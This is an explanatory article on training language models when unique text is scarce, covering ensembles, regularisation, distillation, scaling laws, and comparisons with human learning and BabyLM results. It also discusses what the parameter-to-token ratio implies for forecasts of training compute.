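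Larger ensemble members also helped. For each model size, Kim and colleagues fitted a curve to estimate the loss of an ensemble with unlimited members. They then fitted a second curve through those limits to estimate the loss when the members also grow without limit. This gave a loss of 3.17, for a data efficiency of 5.17. It is their least certain estimate because it extrapolates twice. The best ensemble they trained, five models of 1.4 billion parameters each, reached a loss of 3.75.

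Each member of these ensembles was trained for twice the epochs and with half the weight decay that suited a single model. A slightly overfitted model performs worse alone but contributes more to an ensemble, because averaging removes some of the overfitting. Training five members for 16 epochs each would take about 1.3 × 10²⁰ operations, nearly 50 times as many as the best model trained with the ordinary recipe.

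Kim and colleagues chose their recipes by validation loss and only then looked at other benchmarks. On three sets of questions about science and everyday physical reasoning, the best ensemble did about 9% better on average than the best model trained with the usual decay.

The joint recipe kept a data efficiency above five at each corpus size up to 1.6 billion tokens. The fitted curves for the recipes have nearly equal exponents, 0.23 to 0.24, and similar ideal losses. If the exponents and ideal losses were exactly equal, data efficiency would be the same at any corpus size. But modern training corpora are thousands of times larger than 1.6 billion tokens, and each curve is fitted to only four points.

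Kim and colleagues favour an explanation from a 2023 theory by Allen-Zhu and Li, in which several features of an input can each identify the right answer. A single network learns one of these features and training then does little to make it learn the others, while separately trained networks learn different ones. Kim and colleagues also cite other theorists' models of learning in which an ensemble does not beat a single network with the same total number of parameters.

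### Why averaging helps most late in training

Yang and colleagues worked out in November 2026 how overfitting and ensembling interact over a long run. Consider the errors of M models on the same input. Squaring their average gives M products of an error with itself and M(M − 1) products of errors from different models, all divided by M². If S is the expected square of one model's error and X is the expected product of the errors of two different models, the loss of the ensemble is

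X + (S − X)/M

For example, if S is 1 and X is 0.6, averaging four models gives a loss of 0.7, averaging eight gives 0.65, and the loss can't go below 0.6 with any number of models. X includes the mistakes that all members share because they learned from the same text. S − X is the variance between members, and averaging divides it by M.

Yang and colleagues analysed models with fixed random features at the interpolation threshold, where there are as many parameters as training examples. Late in training, the variance between ensemble members (S) grows with the square root of training time, while the rest of the error (X) stays bounded. A single model therefore has to stop early to avoid this growth in error, but a large ensemble can usually train for longer and learn more from the data. The best stopping time grows in proportion to the number of members (M) in some cases and as M^(2/3) in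 another, but levels off in yet another. As computation grows, the best number of members grows at least as fast as the training time of each.

The language-model experiments agree with the general picture. On 100 million tokens, averaging reduced the late rise in validation loss and made the loss reach its minimum later. Averaging four models also gave a loss 0.16 nats lower than one model of twice the width, which uses about the same computation. Both setups trained for the same length of time, though, so some of the gap could come from the wider model overfitting sooner.

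In the theory, the square-root growth occurs only at the threshold, where the number of parameters equals the number of examples. The theory also assumes squared error and noiseless targets. It explains why ensembles can help, but it can't be used to predict the gain for a transformer with many parameters per token.

### Distilling an ensemble into one small model

An ensemble of eight models takes eight times as much computation to run as one member. Kim and colleagues reduced this computation by distillation. They had eight 300-million-parameter models generate text together, mixed it with the original 200 million tokens, and trained a new 300-million-parameter model on the mixture.

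| Model | Parameters when running | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| One model, heavier weight decay | 300 million | 3.57 |
| Eight-model ensemble | 2.4 billion | 3.32 |
| Student trained on the ensemble's text | 300 million | 3.36 |

The student kept 83% of the improvement and did better than the estimate for an infinitely large single model. It matched an ensemble of four. (The eight-model ensemble did slightly better than the 3.34 limit above, probably because its members had settings tuned for ensembling.)

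The student also beat the unregularised 300-million-parameter model by 7% on the three benchmarks. This suggests that the extra parameters are useful mainly during training, because a small network can represent most of what the ensemble learned but doesn't get there through ordinary training on 200 million tokens.

Distillation can save data even without a larger teacher. In another test, a single 300-million-parameter model generated text, and a fresh student of the same size trained on that text plus the original text. The student's loss matched the 3.43 limit, well below its teacher's. Other researchers have found that models get worse when trained on their own output, but here the training data still included the real tokens. Kim and colleagues again cite Allen-Zhu and Li, who showed that a student with its own random starting values learns its teacher's features on top of its own, and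 so acts as an implicit ensemble of two.

The generated text adds to D but not to U, because everything in it comes from the original corpus. A student can therefore have a conventional ratio of tokens seen to parameters while its ratio of unique tokens to parameters stays below one.

### Masked inputs and diffusion models

Some researchers have proposed diffusion language models for small corpora. These models train by hiding a random share of the tokens in a passage and predicting them from the rest. The hidden tokens change each epoch, so the prediction task differs each time a passage is repeated. Two groups reported that diffusion models beat ordinary language models when text is scarce.

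Xu and colleagues repeated the comparison on 100 million tokens with models of 257 million parameters, using the usual weight decay and then much heavier decay.

| Model | Weight decay of 0.1 | Heavy weight decay |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, predicts the next token | 3.88 | 3.42 |
| Diffusion, predicts hidden tokens | 3.60 | 3.48 |

With the usual weight decay, the diffusion model does much better than the ordinary model, but mostly because the ordinary model is poorly regularised. The remaining difference of 0.06 doesn't show that the ordinary model is better, because the diffusion model's score is only an upper bound on its true loss. The result was the same at two other model sizes. Any large figure for data efficiency should be checked for how well the baseline was tuned.

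Random masking still helped when Xu and colleagues added it to an ordinary model. Their method, masked-input regularisation, trains on each passage twice, once as written and once with a random share of tokens replaced by a blank marker. Both times, the model predicts the next token of the original passage. The total loss is the ordinary loss plus a constant times the loss on the masked copy. After training, the model runs like any other.

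When added to heavy weight decay, masking lowered the loss by about 0.006 nats at 72 million parameters and by about 0.03 at the largest sizes. At 1.4 billion parameters, the loss fell from 3.347 to 3.317. Masking lowered the loss for all five random seeds at all five sizes. It also lowered the loss at all five sizes on a corpus of mostly computer code, although the researchers had tuned the method only on web text. They estimate that masking helps about as much as training on 1.3 times as much unique text.

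A model that has seen a passage several times can recognise it from a rare name and reproduce what follows. Masking sometimes hides the name, so the model must use patterns that also hold in other passages. Xu and colleagues proved a version of this argument for a simplified model, in which the benefit also grows with model capacity. Their token counts fit the argument reasonably well. The largest gains came after rare names, foreign words, broken word pieces and messy web markup, often in predicting an ordinary word or a comma. Masking lowered the loss by at least one nat on 6.6% of tokens but raised it by at least that much on 5.4%.

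At 1.4 billion parameters, six of eight scores on other tests improved. The score on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, rose by 10.2 points, which is rare for a gain of 0.03 nats. The score on SciQ, a set of science questions, rose by only 2.2 points.

Masking roughly doubles the computation per training step. Training a second ensemble member also doubles the computation, and according to the curve for 300-million-parameter models it lowers the loss by about 0.1 nats, several times as much as masking does. But the ensemble then takes twice as much computation to run, while masking does not add any computation at that stage.

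### The Slowrun benchmark

The research group Q Labs runs a public challenge called Slowrun, in which participants train on 100 million tokens of web text with unlimited computation and try to reach the lowest validation loss. According to Q Labs' *NanoGPT Slowrun* (2026), within a few weeks an ensemble of ten models with 1.8 billion parameters each matched a standard baseline trained on a billion tokens, a tenfold gain in data efficiency. Each model has 18 parameters per unique training token, and the ensemble has 180.

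These models also reuse some of their layers. Each has 30 layers, and for the second half of training the data pass through layers 15 to 24 four more times before reaching the last five. One prediction then takes 70 layer passes instead of 30. This adds computation per token without adding parameters, so the estimate of 2N operations is too low by a factor of about 2.3.

Slowrun's factor of ten isn't comparable with Kim and colleagues' 5.17. They measured against an ordinary recipe whose model size and epoch count they had tuned for the corpus, while Slowrun uses a fixed public baseline. The two also use different text.

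Training ten models from scratch to make an ensemble takes a lot of compute. *q0* (Mandal, Berman and colleagues, 2026), a Q Labs paper on the same benchmark, presents a way to get many members from one training run. The method raises and lowers the learning rate in two-epoch cycles and saves a snapshot of the model at the end of each cycle. The high learning rate moves the model to a new region of parameter space, and the low learning rate, combined with high weight decay, lets it settle there. From an early point in the run, each cycle also trains the model to match the previous snapshot's full output probabilities, so that later members improve on earlier ones. The method uses a small held-out set of text to decide how much weight each snapshot gets in the ensemble.

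The table gives the loss for several ways of spending the same number of epochs on 100 million tokens.

| Total epochs | How the epochs were spent | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | One model | 3.802 |
| 1 | One model, averaging four late snapshots | 3.765 |
| 4 | Four models, one epoch each | 3.687 |
| 4 | Two models, two epochs each | 3.501 |
| 4 | One model | 3.365 |
| 4 | One model, averaging four snapshots from the last epoch | 3.326 |
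| 256 | Eight models, 32 epochs each | 3.048 |
| 256 | Full q0 method, two runs | 3.003 |

At four epochs, training an ensemble of separate models is a poor choice, because each model is still far from its own best loss. Ensembles become worthwhile only after each member has trained for enough epochs. Mandal and colleagues found that a single run was best up to roughly 128 epochs in total, and that each further run was worth adding only after the total had about doubled again.

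The q0 method reached the loss of the eight-model ensemble in about 56 epochs instead of 256. Removing the step that trains each snapshot to match its predecessor raised q0's loss at 256 epochs from 3.003 to 3.028, so that step provides more than half of the gain over the ensemble. Training for nearly four times as long as 256 epochs lowered the loss only from 3.003 to 2.987 and raised data efficiency from about 12 to 12.9.

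The improvement on other tests is less clear. The full method beat the eight-model ensemble by 0.8 to 1.8 percentage points on the three benchmarks, but the standard errors are about as large, at 1.0 to 1.3 points. The best version averages 128 snapshots, so it needs 128 forward passes per token, though 16 do nearly as well. Mandal and colleagues acknowledge that this much computation is prohibitive in many settings. They suggest distilling the ensemble into one model but did not try it.

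Similar methods appear to work on other kinds of data. *Towards Universal Data-Efficient Pretraining* (Satheesh, Mandal and colleagues, 2026) applied one recipe to text descriptions of molecules, DNA sequences and crystal structures. A single run matched baselines trained on up to 56 times as much unique data for molecules and 24 times as much for DNA and crystals. The baselines used each field's established recipes, so these large factors may partly reflect a lack of tuning for training repeatedly on the same data.

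### A scaling law with a term for ensembles

In October 2026 Baron and colleagues published a law that covers all these choices at once. Vegesna and colleagues, who include Baron, describe it in their post. Writing k for the number of epochs and M for the number of ensemble members, it is

L = E + A/N^α + B/(Uk)^β + P(k − 1)^δ × (N/U^γ)^κ − F/(N^ν U^ε k^ρ) × (1 − 1/M)^μ

The first three terms are the Chinchilla law, and the fourth is an overfitting penalty like the one that Lovelace and colleagues proposed. The last term is the gain from ensembling, which is zero for one model and rises towards a ceiling as more models are added. Yang and colleagues' formula has the same form, since X + (S − X)/M equals S − (S − X)(1 − 1/M). On that reading, F and the three exponents below it describe how the variance between members changes with model size, corpus size and training time.

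Earlier scaling laws for training on repeated data kept weight decay fixed, but Baron and colleagues fitted a rule for choosing it. For each combination of model size, corpus size and epoch count, they tried a grid of learning rates and weight decays and fitted a curved surface to the losses to find the best pair. They then fitted power laws to these best values and found that the best weight decay grows steeply with the number of epochs and the size of the model.

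They tested the rule with 16 times the computation of the runs used to fit it. Its settings came within 0.01 nats of the best loss on every axis they tested, while each earlier rule of thumb failed to do so on at least one. With the decay scaled this way and with ensembling, the loss on a fixed corpus keeps falling as computation grows. This is more useful than the individual gains in efficiency because a developer can choose settings for a large run without searching for them at full scale.

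### The extrapolation to 5 trillion tokens

Vegesna and colleagues applied the law to a corpus of 5 trillion tokens and a budget of 10²⁹ operations. The rule of twenty gives a limit of 250 billion parameters for that corpus. The law gives about 7,000 times as many, or 1.75 quadrillion, which is roughly 350 parameters per unique token.

The tests at 16 times the fitted computation are very far from this budget. The proposed budget is some 40 million times the computation used in the largest Slowrun run by Mandal and colleagues, which trained a 1.8-billion-parameter model for 960 epochs and took about 2 × 10²¹ operations, counting the repeated layers. The corpus is also 100,000 times the size of the 50-million-token one on which Vegesna and colleagues illustrate their weight-decay rule.

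The law has 14 fitted constants, compared with five in the Chinchilla law, and small errors in its exponents grow when it is extrapolated this far. For example, an error of 0.1 in γ, which controls how much extra text reduces overfitting, changes U^γ by a factor of 3.2 when the corpus grows 100,000-fold. The model size that gives a particular penalty changes by the same factor. The other exponents add more error, so the estimate of 7,000 could easily be wrong by a factor of ten.

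The penalty term is also zero after one epoch, however large the model, so the law cannot describe a result from Muennighoff and colleagues, in which oversized models did worse than smaller ones after a single pass over the data. They used ordinary weight decay, and the new rule may prevent this.

Magic's *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026), a report by a company developing coding agents, puts the cost of a run with about half of GPT-3's computation at roughly $0.5 million, and a run ten times larger at about $4 million. At those prices, the budget of 10²⁹ operations would cost between $250 billion and $320 billion. Running the resulting ensemble would take 3.5 × 10¹⁵ operations per token, or about one cent at the same prices. A thousand-token answer would cost around $10, so the ensemble would need to be distilled before being served.

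The possible gain in loss is modest by comparison. If the curves of Kim and colleagues held at 5 trillion tokens, the ordinary recipe would be about 0.17 nats above the ideal loss and the joint recipe about 0.12. That 0.05-nat gap would still be hard to close otherwise, because the developer would need about five times as much new text. The curves end at 1.6 billion tokens, so this extrapolates by a factor of 3,000.

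The evidence that extra parameters can help is much stronger than the evidence for the specific ratio of parameters to tokens. Several groups have trained models with 7 to 18 parameters per unique token that beat smaller models or form ensembles far ahead of the baseline. Nobody has tested hundreds of parameters per token in one network, or shown that any of these methods works on a corpus of trillions of tokens.

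### Whether an ensemble is one larger model

The 1.75 quadrillion parameters are the total across all the models in the ensemble, so the post's title, *Quadrillion-parameter transformers and how to train them*, suggests larger individual models than the law implies are best.

Counting the parameters of all the ensemble's members together is reasonable in some respects, because the total determines the memory and computation needed to serve the ensemble. Eight separate networks are mathematically the same as one network eight times as wide in which every connection between the eight parts is fixed at zero. The ensemble has eight times the parameters of one member, while a fully connected network of that width would have about 64 times.

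Each of the ensemble's eight members minimises its own loss, with no signal from the others, so they can't divide up what there is to learn. All eight have to learn the same grammar and common facts. The distilled student kept most of the gain with an eighth of the parameters, which shows how much of this learning is duplicated. A trillion parameters spread over an ensemble therefore probably store less than a trillion in one network, but they generalise better when text is scarce.

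The total of 1.75 quadrillion parameters probably includes several snapshots of the same run, which are the same parameters at different times. Training that many separate parameters for one pass over 5 trillion tokens would take 5.3 × 10²⁸ operations, so a budget of 10²⁹ would allow fewer than two epochs. But Vegesna and colleagues write that the models train for several epochs each. If each run lasted four epochs, the budget would cover about 830 trillion distinct parameters, roughly 3,300 times the Chinchilla figure.

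## The argument from human learners

Vegesna and colleagues open their post by comparing language models with people. A human brain has far more connections than any language model has parameters, yet a person learns to talk and reason from far less text. The pseudonymous essayist Gwern (2024), in *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*, had already made a similar argument and proposed a way to train a model with a brain's proportions. Put together, the argument has five premises:

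1. A human brain has about 100 trillion synapses, the connections between nerve cells, and each one counts as a parameter.
2. A person learns language from about 200 million tokens.
3. That is one token for every 500,000 parameters, while Chinchilla had twenty tokens for every parameter. The two ratios differ by a factor of ten million.
4. People generalise better than language models from the same amount of text.
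5. The number of parameters explains why.

If all five hold, a much larger model trained on a small amount of text should generalise as people do. Vegesna and colleagues apply the human ratio to a corpus of 30 trillion tokens and conclude that the model should have quintillions of parameters, rather than the 1.5 trillion that the rule of twenty gives. They offer model size as one clue to the gap between people and models, which they put at a factor of a million. Their own token counts, 30 trillion and 200 million, give a factor of 150,000.

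The estimate of 200 million tokens is reasonable. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues, 2025) reports that children hear 2 to 7 million words a year, including overheard speech. Two hundred million tokens is about 150 million words, which someone at the top of that range would hear by the age of 21. Reading for an hour a day would add about 5 million words a year, so a well-read adult's total could be two or three times as high. This hardly matters, because the ratios differ by a factor of ten million.

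### What a synapse is worth

The synapse count is much less certain. *The scale of the brain vs machine learning* (2022), a blog post, starts from 16 billion neurons in the cortex and 1,000 to 10,000 synapses for each neuron of the main type, which gives 16 trillion to 160 trillion synapses. Only a small part of the cortex deals with language. If that part held 5% of the synapses in the low estimate, it would have 800 billion, or 4,000 for every token a person hears.

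It is also unclear how much one synapse stores. Neuroscientists who measured synapses in rat brains in 2015 could distinguish about 26 strengths, or 4.7 bits. That is close to the 3.6 bits per parameter that Morris and colleagues measured in language models, but the synapse figure is based on the number of possible strengths, while the parameter figure measures memorised text. A 32-bit parameter can take billions of values and still holds fewer than four bits of memorised text, so a synapse with 26 possible strengths may hold much less than 4.7 bits. Gwern mentions the opposite view, that a synapse does the work of thousands of parameters.

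These uncertainties could raise or lower the ratio by a factor of a thousand, so the figure of 500,000 parameters per token is a guess. But even at the low end, a brain would have hundreds of parameters for every token, so the claim that people learn with far more parameters than tokens looks safe.

### Sight, memory and evolution as extra data

People also learn from what they see, hear and touch. Gwern estimates that an image contains a few hundred to a thousand tokens of information, based on how image models process images. A child who took in one new image a second, at 250 tokens each, for 16 hours a day would receive about 95 billion tokens by age 18. The brain would then have about 1,000 synapses per token instead of 500,000. To reach Chinchilla's ratio, the child would need about 5 million tokens every waking second.

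Counting sensory input therefore still leaves the brain with far more parameters than tokens, but it makes the claim that people learn better from the same amount of data much weaker. Ninety-five billion tokens is about a third of what OpenAI used to train GPT-3. If all of it counts, people are no longer 150,000 times as efficient as language models.

Gwern replies that most sensory input is redundant, since someone looking at a screen for an hour receives very little new information. Gwern also points out that blind and deaf people often have normal fluid intelligence (the ability to reason about new problems), although they do much worse on language tasks. This is good evidence that no single sense is essential, but weaker evidence that the senses as a whole are unimportant, because a blind child still hears, touches and moves.

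The brain also appears to replay some experiences, much as developers train a model on the same data for several epochs. Replay adds no unique tokens, so the human ratio of 500,000 parameters per unique token is best compared with models trained repeatedly on small corpora. The largest single networks in the Slowrun challenge have 18 parameters per unique token, so the gap to the brain is a factor of about 28,000 rather than ten million.

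A further objection is that evolution has already trained the brain. The human genome has about 3 billion base pairs, which can carry at most 6 billion bits. Specifying 100 trillion synapses at 4.7 bits each would take about 80,000 times as much, so the genome cannot store a trained brain's synapses the way a file stores a trained model's weights. But 6 billion bits is still six times the information in the 200 million tokens of language a person hears, using the earlier estimate of 5 bits per token for a corpus of this size. Even if only a small share of the genome concerns the brain, evolution may have supplied a useful amount of information.

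Evolution may also have supplied good settings for learning, such as a wiring plan and rules for changing synapses. Kim and colleagues doubled a model's data efficiency just by retuning weight decay and the number of epochs, and evolution has had hundreds of millions of years to make such adjustments. Gwern doubts that people inherit much of use, because a human baby cannot crawl for its first 5,000 hours while some prey animals can run within hours of birth. This makes inherited skills unlikely, but a baby could still inherit an excellent learning rule.

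### Whether people learn more from each token

People are not especially good at minimising validation loss, the measure that researchers use to compare training recipes. Gwern writes that even GPT-2, OpenAI's small language model from 2019, appears to predict the next token better than a person can, though people far outperform it on almost everything else. The claim that people generalise better must therefore refer to something other than validation loss, such as reasoning about unfamiliar problems or avoiding simple mistakes.

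Most of the evidence that larger models help when text is scarce is lower validation loss. A reduction of 0.3 nats shows that a model has learned more from its corpus, but the model may already predict text better than people do, so the reduction is only indirect evidence that it is becoming more like a person.

People also have much less factual knowledge than language models. Gwern doubts that anyone could come close to a large model on a broad set of factual questions. The training text of a model trained on trillions of tokens covers contract law, Python and Portuguese history, and the model could not have learned those facts from a child's conversations, however well it generalised. Some of the extra training data therefore gives models a breadth of knowledge that people don't have.

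In several narrow comparisons, networks learn about as much from each example as people or animals do. Gwern's examples include models that translate a language they have never seen after reading one grammar book, and transformers that researchers compared with chicks raised in virtual reality. Gwern finds it puzzling that models that learn so well from little data still need so much of it in pretraining. One possible answer is that a model needs the large corpus before it can learn from a few examples, much as a child relies on evolution and the senses.

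### Whether size explains the difference

In an online question-and-answer session in 2014, the neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton noted that a brain has about 10¹⁴ synapses but a life lasts only about 10⁹ seconds, or roughly 100,000 synapses for every second of experience. Large language models are the reverse, with perhaps a hundredth as many connections as a brain and thousands of times as much text as a person encounters.

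Hinton's conclusion differs from that of Vegesna and colleagues. In a 2023 interview, which Gwern quotes, Hinton suggested that GPT-4 may have "a much better learning algorithm than us", since it knows far more than any person but has far fewer connections than a human brain. On this view, brains and language models are good at different things. A brain has to learn from few experiences but can have a great many connections. A language model can train on as much text as its developer can collect, but every extra parameter increases the computation needed to process each token.

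The best ratio of tokens to parameters can differ enormously between the data-limited and compute-limited cases, so the ten-million-fold gap between the human ratio and Chinchilla's is a poor measure of how badly sized current models are. For a corpus of 30 trillion tokens, a model with the human ratio would take ten million times as much computation per epoch as one with Chinchilla's ratio. The human comparison is more relevant to a developer with only 200 million tokens.

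That is also exactly the size of the corpus that Kim and colleagues used. Their most optimistic extrapolation gives a data efficiency of about five, and the best q0 result on Slowrun is about 13. Both are large gains for language modelling but tiny beside a factor of 150,000. If size explains most of the human advantage, it must do so through an effect that these experiments don't show, either because the models are still too small or because the training method is wrong.

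Some biological evidence also counts against size. Gwern observes that brain volume has a small effect on intelligence among people, that children who lose half their brain early in life can develop well, and that chimpanzees, with less than a third of a human's brain, seem competitive with some people on some tasks. A supporter could reply that a brain with 500,000 synapses per token has so much spare capacity that losing half makes little difference, but then a much smaller brain would do nearly as well, and the full 100 trillion synapses would not be needed to explain human learning. Chimpanzees raised among people also hear plenty of speech without acquiring a child's grammar, so a very high ratio of synapses to tokens is not enough on its own.

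Brains may use more parameters than they need. *Addendum to the Surprising Parameter Efficiency of Vision Models* (2024), by the same blogger as the synapse estimate, puts human-level vision at between 1 and 10 billion parameters. It adds that language models with 70 billion parameters seemed to cover most of the human range of ability by 2024. If brains do use more than they need, their size might reflect the limits of nerve cells and tell us little about how to train a transformer.

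Gwern rejects two other explanations for the human advantage, that the brain has a better architecture than a transformer or that it has a better learning rule. Researchers have proposed biologically plausible learning rules since 1949, and none has beaten backpropagation, the standard way of working out how to change each parameter. The human brain also looks much like an enlarged primate brain. These points are reasonable, but nobody knows which learning rule the brain uses, so the failure of the proposed ones is only weak evidence that the brain's rule is no better than backpropagation.

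Children can also choose what to learn. In theory, a learner who picks the most informative examples can need exponentially fewer of them, and Gwern accepts that this could account for the whole gap. But children's actual choices don't look very efficient. They watch the same video hundreds of times, and as a child Gwern spent weeks making Mario jump into the first pit of a video game to hear the sound effect. These examples leave out children's ability to ask questions and get answers, though.

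### What child-scale training has shown

The BabyLM Challenge, an annual competition to train the best language model on roughly as many words as a child hears, provides more controlled evidence. One track is limited to 100 million words and another to 10 million. The original corpus was mostly transcribed or scripted speech, and much of it was suitable for children. One of the main tests, BLiMP, consists of pairs of nearly identical sentences, only one of which is grammatical. A model gets a pair right if it gives the grammatical sentence a higher probability, so guessing scores 50%.

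The first competition, in 2023, showed that a model can learn a lot of grammar from 100 million words. Warstadt and colleagues report that the winning model scored 85% on BLiMP, about 3 percentage points below people. Llama 2, with 70 billion parameters and 2 trillion training tokens, scored 84%.

The winning model owed much of its success to an efficient transformer design. Its developers trained it for more than 450 epochs on the larger corpus and more than 2,000 on the smaller one. It learned by predicting hidden words, as diffusion models do, which probably helps explain why it could be trained on the same text so many times. Shorter training passages and distillation also helped. The most popular idea, tried by 13 of the 31 teams, was to order the text from easy to hard, as a parent or school might, but this mostly produced no consistent improvement. Adding images, audio or music did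 not reliably help.

Some teams did better with larger models, while others did well with very small ones. Warstadt and colleagues called for more controlled studies.

The third competition, in 2025, limited training to ten passes over the text, partly because a child is unlikely to hear the same text hundreds of times. Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge*, found that changes to architecture and training objective again worked best, and that scores in the two text-only tracks were not strongly related to the amount of training computation. Another track tested learning from a teacher, in which a larger model corrected or graded what the student model wrote. The best entry in that track scored 54.4 on language tasks, compared with 63.0 for the best baseline trained on 100 million words of ordinary text. This is some evidence against the idea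 that interaction is what models lack, although grading a model's stories is a poor substitute for the interaction a child gets.

The models still lack abilities that people learn from similar amounts of language. The organisers tried testing them with examples in the prompt, but models trained on so little text did not reliably learn from the examples. They cite earlier work in which the mechanism for this kind of learning appears only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens. The models also did worse than people on tests of language understanding, even after fine-tuning.

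Results from 2026 allow a rough comparison of model sizes on the 10-million-word corpus. *Looped GPT-BERT* (2026) compares a 12-million-parameter model that reuses its layers with two official baselines. Brasoveanu, Takmaz and Dotlačil (2026), in *Relational Attention for Data-Efficient Language Modeling*, added a form of attention that passes on relations between words as well as the words themselves. *Different Corpora, Different Skills?* (2026) covers three larger or mid-sized models and reports that its tokenizer splits the corpus into 19.5 million tokens. The table uses that count for every model, so the ratios are approximate.

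| Model | Parameters | Parameters per unique token | BLiMP score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looped GPT-BERT | 12 million | 0.6 | 71.2% |
| GPT-BERT baseline | 31 million | 1.6 | 71.7% |
| Llama-style model | 58 million | 3 | about 69% |
| GPT-2 baseline | 124 million | 6 | 65.2% |
| Relational attention | 136 million | 7 | 72.3% |
| Llama-style model | 360 million | 18 | about 70% |
| GPT-2-style model | 705 million | 36 | about 70% |

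The score has no clear relationship with model size. The best and worst models have almost the same number of parameters, and the smallest does better than the largest. The larger of the two GPT-2 designs scores about five points higher, but different groups trained them with different recipes. In the one study with three sizes, twelve times as many parameters raised the score by about a point. Increasing the training text from 10 million to 37 million words raised the score of the 360-million-parameter model by nearly five points.

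Design changes made a clearer difference. Brasoveanu and colleagues tested their attention method against ordinary transformers of the same depth and width. Their best model scored 70.7% on BLiMP, compared with 68.2% for the best ordinary one.

This evidence weakens the argument from size less than it seems to. Brasoveanu and colleagues trained their 10-million-word comparison models without weight decay, and Kim and colleagues found that increasing model size stops helping when weight decay is light. BLiMP also tests only grammar, on which small models already do well. Using the same corpus for every model size may put large models at a further disadvantage. In *What Should Baby Models Read?* (2024), smaller models did best on a varied mixture and larger ones on books from Project Gutenberg, which are richer and more complex. *Baby Scale* (2026) notes that researchers know much less about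 scaling at these sizes than at larger ones. The estimate for the brain is still about 14,000 times the highest ratio in the table, 36 parameters per token.

### Gwern's proposal

Gwern proposes training a model at something like the brain's ratio of parameters to data. The model would be a dense transformer or a simpler fully connected network with more than 10 trillion parameters, and possibly more than 100 trillion. The training corpus would have about 100 million words, as in BabyLM, or about 133 million tokens. The model would therefore have between 75,000 and 750,000 parameters per token.

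Gwern argues that in ordinary training a network settles into the nearest solution that fits its data, and that this solution consists largely of memorised text and statistical shortcuts, which work well on typical questions but fail on unusual ones. A solution based on the true underlying rules may have very different parameter values. Raising the learning rate very high would catapult the network out of the first solution, and lowering it again would let the network settle into a better one. Repeating this cycle many times would move the network towards solutions that generalise more widely.

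The enormous size is meant to make this possible. Researchers have found that good solutions in large networks are often connected by paths along which the loss stays low, and Gwern expects such an oversized network to have many of these paths. Networks in studies of grokking, or of resistance to deliberately misleading inputs, tend to be several orders of magnitude larger than seems reasonable, so Gwern multiplies the roughly one trillion parameters of a GPT-4-level model by 100 to get a rough estimate of 100 trillion.

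The small corpus would have to be varied and free of duplicates, so that memorising it brings little benefit. Each training batch should cover as many different skills as possible. Gwern prefers deep networks to wide ones and thinks heavy weight decay alone would probably not move the parameters far enough. During training, the loss would jump at each rise in the learning rate and then fall to a new low. Performance on new problems would stay poor for a long time, then improve suddenly across many tasks.

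If people learn this way, it would explain several odd facts about them. People forget most of their early childhood and memorise text badly, as one would expect if learning keeps overwriting details. Children go through phases of making new kinds of mistakes before mastering a skill. In one theory of sleep, the brain strengthens synapses during the day and shrinks them all at night, much as weight decay shrinks a model's weights. These parallels are suggestive, but each has other explanations and none is a test of the proposal.

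A human-sized model, with 100 trillion parameters, would take surprisingly little computation to train. By the 6ND formula, one pass over 133 million tokens takes 8 × 10²² operations, about a quarter of what OpenAI used for GPT-3. Memory is a bigger obstacle, since the parameters alone would fill 200 terabytes at 16 bits each. Gwern is also unclear about how long to train, calling for relatively few steps in the summary but long serial training with many steps in the main text.

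The closest existing experiment tested the q0 method of Mandal and colleagues, which also cycles the learning rate. The models' loss improved gradually, with no sign of a sudden change. But these models are thousands of times smaller than the ones Gwern has in mind, and a change that affected only rare, difficult problems might not show up in average loss.

Gwern therefore suggests starting with small-scale tests on hard problems. In one test, a researcher would select the hardest 0.1% of arithmetic problems, as judged by an existing language model, and keep them for testing. The researcher would then train small models under many learning-rate schedules, ignore their average scores, and look for a schedule that makes errors on the hard problems fall with a steeper exponent as training grows. A model trained on that schedule could start out worse than a conventional one and still overtake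 it. Finally, the researcher would examine the network to check that it had learned a real method for arithmetic, as Nanda and colleagues did for modular addition.

The other test is on image classifiers, which are easily fooled by changes to an image too small for a person to notice. Most explanations of this weakness give no reason to expect that an unusual learning-rate schedule alone would let a small network overcome it. If catapulting produced a small classifier that was accurate and hard to fool, that would be good evidence for the theory. Many of the experiments would need only one graphics processor.

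Gwern rates the proposal "unlikely" to be right, one step below "possible" on a scale from "certain" to "impossible", and gives its importance the top score of 10. The "unlikely" rating had not changed as of the last revision, in June 2026. It seems about right for the full theory, which needs the brain comparison, the catapulting mechanism and the importance of extreme size all to be correct. The small-scale tests are still worth running because they need few resources.

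## What the ratio implies for forecasts of AI progress

Many forecasts of AI progress extend the growth in training computation. At a fixed ratio of tokens to parameters, though, a larger run also needs more text. With r tokens per parameter, a corpus of D tokens suits a model of D/r parameters, and the estimate of 6ND operations becomes

C = 6D²/r

At twenty tokens per parameter, 30 trillion tokens are enough for a model with 1.5 trillion parameters, which takes about 2.7 × 10²⁶ operations to train. To use more computation than that, a developer has to find more text or use a different ratio.

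Because D is squared, ten times as much text supports a hundred times as much computation. If computation grows fivefold a year, the amount of text it needs grows 2.2 times a year. If the supply of web text grows by 3% a year, the computation it can support grows by only about 6% a year.

### Current training runs and the text they need

Epoch AI lists the training run for xAI's Grok 4 as the largest known, at about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. It estimates that computation for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. Each earlier GPT model used roughly a hundred times the computation of the one before. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* calculates that GPT-5 would have needed 10²⁷ operations of pretraining to continue that pattern, but OpenAI did not follow it.

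Some of the strongest models use much less compute. Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, wrote in December 2026 that most of the Claude models released that year took less than 10²⁶ operations, including some that advanced the frontier. His statement appears in 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report on figures the company had just published.

| Training operations | Example | Text needed at 20 tokens per parameter |
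|---|---|---|
| 10²⁶ | Upper limit for most Claude models of 2026 | 18 trillion tokens |
| 2.7 × 10²⁶ | Limit for a 30-trillion-token corpus | 30 trillion tokens |
| 5 × 10²⁶ | Grok 4 | 41 trillion tokens |
| 10²⁷ | GPT-5, had it followed the earlier pattern | 58 trillion tokens |

The last column assumes all the computation goes into pretraining, so it overstates the text needed for any model that was also trained with a lot of reinforcement learning.

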